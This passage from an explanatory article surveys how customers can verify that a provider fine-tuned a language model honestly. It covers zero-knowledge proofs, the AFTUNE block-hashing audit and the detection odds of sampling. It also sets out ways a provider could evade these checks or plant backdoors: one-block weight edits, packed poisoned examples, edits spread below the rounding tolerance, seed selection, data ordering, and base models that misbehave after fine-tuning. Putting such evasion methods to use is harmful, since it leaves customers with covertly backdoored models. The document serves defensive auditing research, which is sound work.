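The largest complete run with a published proof, by number of weights, therefore appears to be the logistic regression that took 100 hours. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' prices for proving whole runs are estimates based on the cost of single steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports combining the proofs of all the steps in a LoRA run into one certificate, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step. As Xia and colleagues note, the paper doesn't report the size of the model, so the result is hard to compare.

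A customer who wanted proofs for a LoRA run on 5,000 examples, one per step, would wait about seven days for the smallest of Liao and colleagues' models, not counting the time needed for commitments. For the slowest model, with new commitments at every step, the wait would be about 46 days. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving such a step takes roughly a thousand times as much computation as the step itself. This is partly because GPUs are designed for 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, while many proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The intermediate values also take up a lot of memory. For one LoRA step on a model with seven billion weights, the software allocates about 2.9 terabytes in total, but it fits on a single GPU because it handles one layer at a time.

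Most systems prove every training step, so the computation required grows in proportion to the length of the run, as Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025) point out. Liang and colleagues avoid this by ignoring the training history. In their system, the provider commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses test data, and the provider proves the model's score. Liang and colleagues estimate 131 seconds for the main operations in a model with 13 billion weights. This method stops a provider from tuning the model to a known test or substituting another model after seeing the test data. But it doesn't protect against a BadNet, which performs normally on any data without the trigger.

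### AFTUNE: hashing a grid of blocks

In March 2026 Jin and colleagues released AFTUNE, a system that reduces the computation needed to check training by repeating only part of it. The training runs at nearly full speed on ordinary GPUs. Afterwards, the customer chooses a sample of it, and a trusted execution environment at the provider recomputes that sample, so the customer never sees the weights.

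AFTUNE divides the run into a grid, with layers along one side and training steps along the other. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, a 32-layer model trained for 128 steps has 8 × 16 = 128 blocks. During training, the provider does the following for each block:

1. Save the activations and gradients that cross the block's edges at every step.
2. Save the weights and optimiser state at the block's beginning and end, or save them less often and recompute the missing ones later.
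3. Hash all of these and send the hashes to the customer.

To check a block, the trusted environment loads the saved values and compares them with the hashes. It then runs the block's layers forwards and backwards, updates the weights, and compares the results with what the provider recorded, allowing for rounding.

The customer can use hashes from a provider it doesn't trust because each block's inputs are its neighbours' outputs, so a false value has to disagree with a correct calculation somewhere. The chain ends at the customer's own examples and labels and at a hash of the base model that the provider published before the contract, none of which the provider can change unnoticed.

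Jin and colleagues measured the cost of training on 2,048 examples with blocks of four layers and eight steps.

| Model and method | Ordinary training | With AFTUNE | Data saved | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, all weights | 114.9 s | 134.9 s (+17%) | 206 GB | 77.5 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 62.8 s | 76.1 s (+21%) | 146 GB | 48.2 s |
| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 79.7 s | 90.1 s (+13%) | 151 GB | 41.1 s |
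| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 45.1 s | 52.5 s (+16%) | 115 GB | 34.2 s |

These runs used SGD, the simplest optimiser. With AdamW, which is more common for language models and keeps more statistics per weight, the overhead for training all of Llama's weights rose from 21% to 33%.

The slowdown is modest, but the checking takes substantial computation. The Llama run has at least 128 blocks, so checking them one after another would take at least 1.7 hours for 76 seconds of training. The blocks are independent, so a provider with enough trusted machines could check many at once, and the checking doesn't occupy the GPUs.

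### How many blocks to check

If a share p of the blocks is false, the chance that n random checks find at least one false block is about 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The same formula applies to looking for triggers in a validation set.

Suppose a training run has 10,000 blocks, as it would for a 32-layer model trained on 160,000 examples in batches of 16. If 1% of the blocks are false, a customer who checks 300 has a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, of catching at least one. If only one block is false, the chance of finding it with 300 checks is 3%, and the customer would need to check 9,500 blocks to raise it to 95%.

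Checking one block takes 48.2 seconds for Llama, so 300 checks take four hours on one machine and 9,500 take more than five days. The training itself would take about 1.7 hours, and the provider would have to store about 11 terabytes until the customer finished checking.

Sampling therefore works well against a provider that cheats throughout the run and poorly against one that cheats once. Jin and colleagues calculated these detection rates for Llama-3.1-8B, again with 2,048 examples and blocks of four layers and eight steps.

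| Tampering | Blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skip a quarter of the training steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poison 10% of the examples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poison 10% of the examples | 10%, input blocks only | 97.8% |
| Replace every layer at one step | 20%, at random | 87.3% |
| Change 20% of the weights | 30%, at random | 51.4% |
| Change 10% of the weights | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

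Checking the input blocks is efficient because poisoned examples have to enter the model there. The 10% in that row seems to refer to all the blocks in the grid. If so, it covers most of the input blocks. A customer worried about poisoning could check every input block.

Editing weights by hand is the obvious attack that needs only one block. The provider trains honestly, changes a few neighbouring layers at a single step, and then continues training. A small poisoning attack might also fit in one block. With batches of 16 and eight steps to a block, one input block could hold 128 poisoned examples, and the 250 used in Souly and colleagues' pretraining attack would need two. Nobody has shown that examples packed so closely would produce a lasting backdoor. A provider who skips training to save money has to do so in many blocks for it to be worthwhile.

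The customer can make falsifying even a single block riskier for the provider by choosing which blocks to check. An edit near the start must survive all later training, so an attacker would prefer a late one. Checking all eight blocks from the final steps takes under seven minutes for Llama and forces the attacker to act earlier. The customer should choose blocks only after the provider has sent every hash. If checking begins during training, the provider can watch which blocks the trusted machines process and learn which ones the customer tends to check.

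All these rates assume that checking a false block exposes it. Jin and colleagues tested this with two published methods of editing a backdoor into a language model. Each method changed four layers, and the recomputed values differed from the recorded ones by far more than rounding could explain. They also searched for the smallest weight changes that would create a backdoor and found them orders of magnitude larger than rounding errors. However, they made the whole change at once. A provider might try to spread it over thousands of steps and keep each part within the tolerance. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a related system for differentially private training that keeps a separate account of tolerated differences and certifies the run only if they stay within set limits.

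AFTUNE also depends on trusted hardware that the provider owns, and researchers who controlled servers with such hardware have repeatedly broken its protections. Jin and colleagues leave these attacks out of their analysis. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't rely on trusted hardware, which is a strong reason to keep trying to reduce the computation it requires.

### What a perfect proof leaves open

Even if a provider could prove every step of a training run without any overhead, the customer would know only that the provider had followed the instructions. The instructions and materials could still be bad.

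If somebody poisoned the dataset before it reached the provider, even honest training would insert the backdoor. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues say that their proofs don't protect against this. As with attestation, the customer also has to supply or inspect the program.

A backdoored base model is just as serious a problem. If the provider published the model's hash before the contract, it can't have tailored the weights to one customer's job, but it could have put in a backdoor that targets all its customers. Gloaguen and colleagues built models that misbehave only after fine-tuning. These would pass every check described here, because the behaviour is activated by the customer's own training, even when the provider runs it correctly.

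Random numbers are the easiest part of training to overlook. They set the order of the examples and, in LoRA, some of the adapter's starting values. A provider that chooses its own seed can try a thousand, keep the one that gives the result it wants, and then provide a valid proof of that training run. Shumailov and colleagues inserted a backdoor by changing only the order of clean data, and in the cryptographers' 2026 theorem the provider tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer.

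A proof therefore needs verified randomness, meaning numbers that the provider could neither choose nor predict. In Waiwitlikhit and colleagues' protocol, the trainer first publishes a commitment to each example, with the commitments sorted into a fixed order. It then uses random bits from a public, timestamped source to decide the order of training. Bell and colleagues also rely on trusted public randomness for private training that anyone can verify. A simpler protocol should be enough when only one customer needs the proof. The provider commits to the program, the data and the base model, and the customer then picks the seed.

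Finally, a proof about training does not show which model answers the customer's requests. AFTUNE can also record those answers, which made Llama-3.1-8B 4% to 14% slower in tests. But a provider that cheats only when the trigger appears will pass an audit of ordinary requests, so the customer would have to check the particular answer that had gone wrong.

### What customers can get today

As of early December 2026, no large commercial fine-tuning service appears to offer customers a replayable training log, a zero-knowledge proof of training or an audit like AFTUNE's. Jin and colleagues say customers of hosted fine-tuning can't verify the work independently. Some vendors have begun to offer proofs for running models. Xia and colleagues list one such system, Attestable, whose vendor reports proving the output of a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens per second, but its proofs don't cover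 training.

The closest commercial option for checking the training is a rented machine with trusted hardware, such as the confidential H100s at Microsoft and Google. Attestation shows which program started, and the customer can supply that program, the data and the seed. Customers who use open-weight models can also check some of the training themselves. For instance, a Tinker customer could probably save a few checkpoints and repeat the steps between them on another company's GPUs. The customer would need to know exactly how the service updates the weights and allow for rounding differences.
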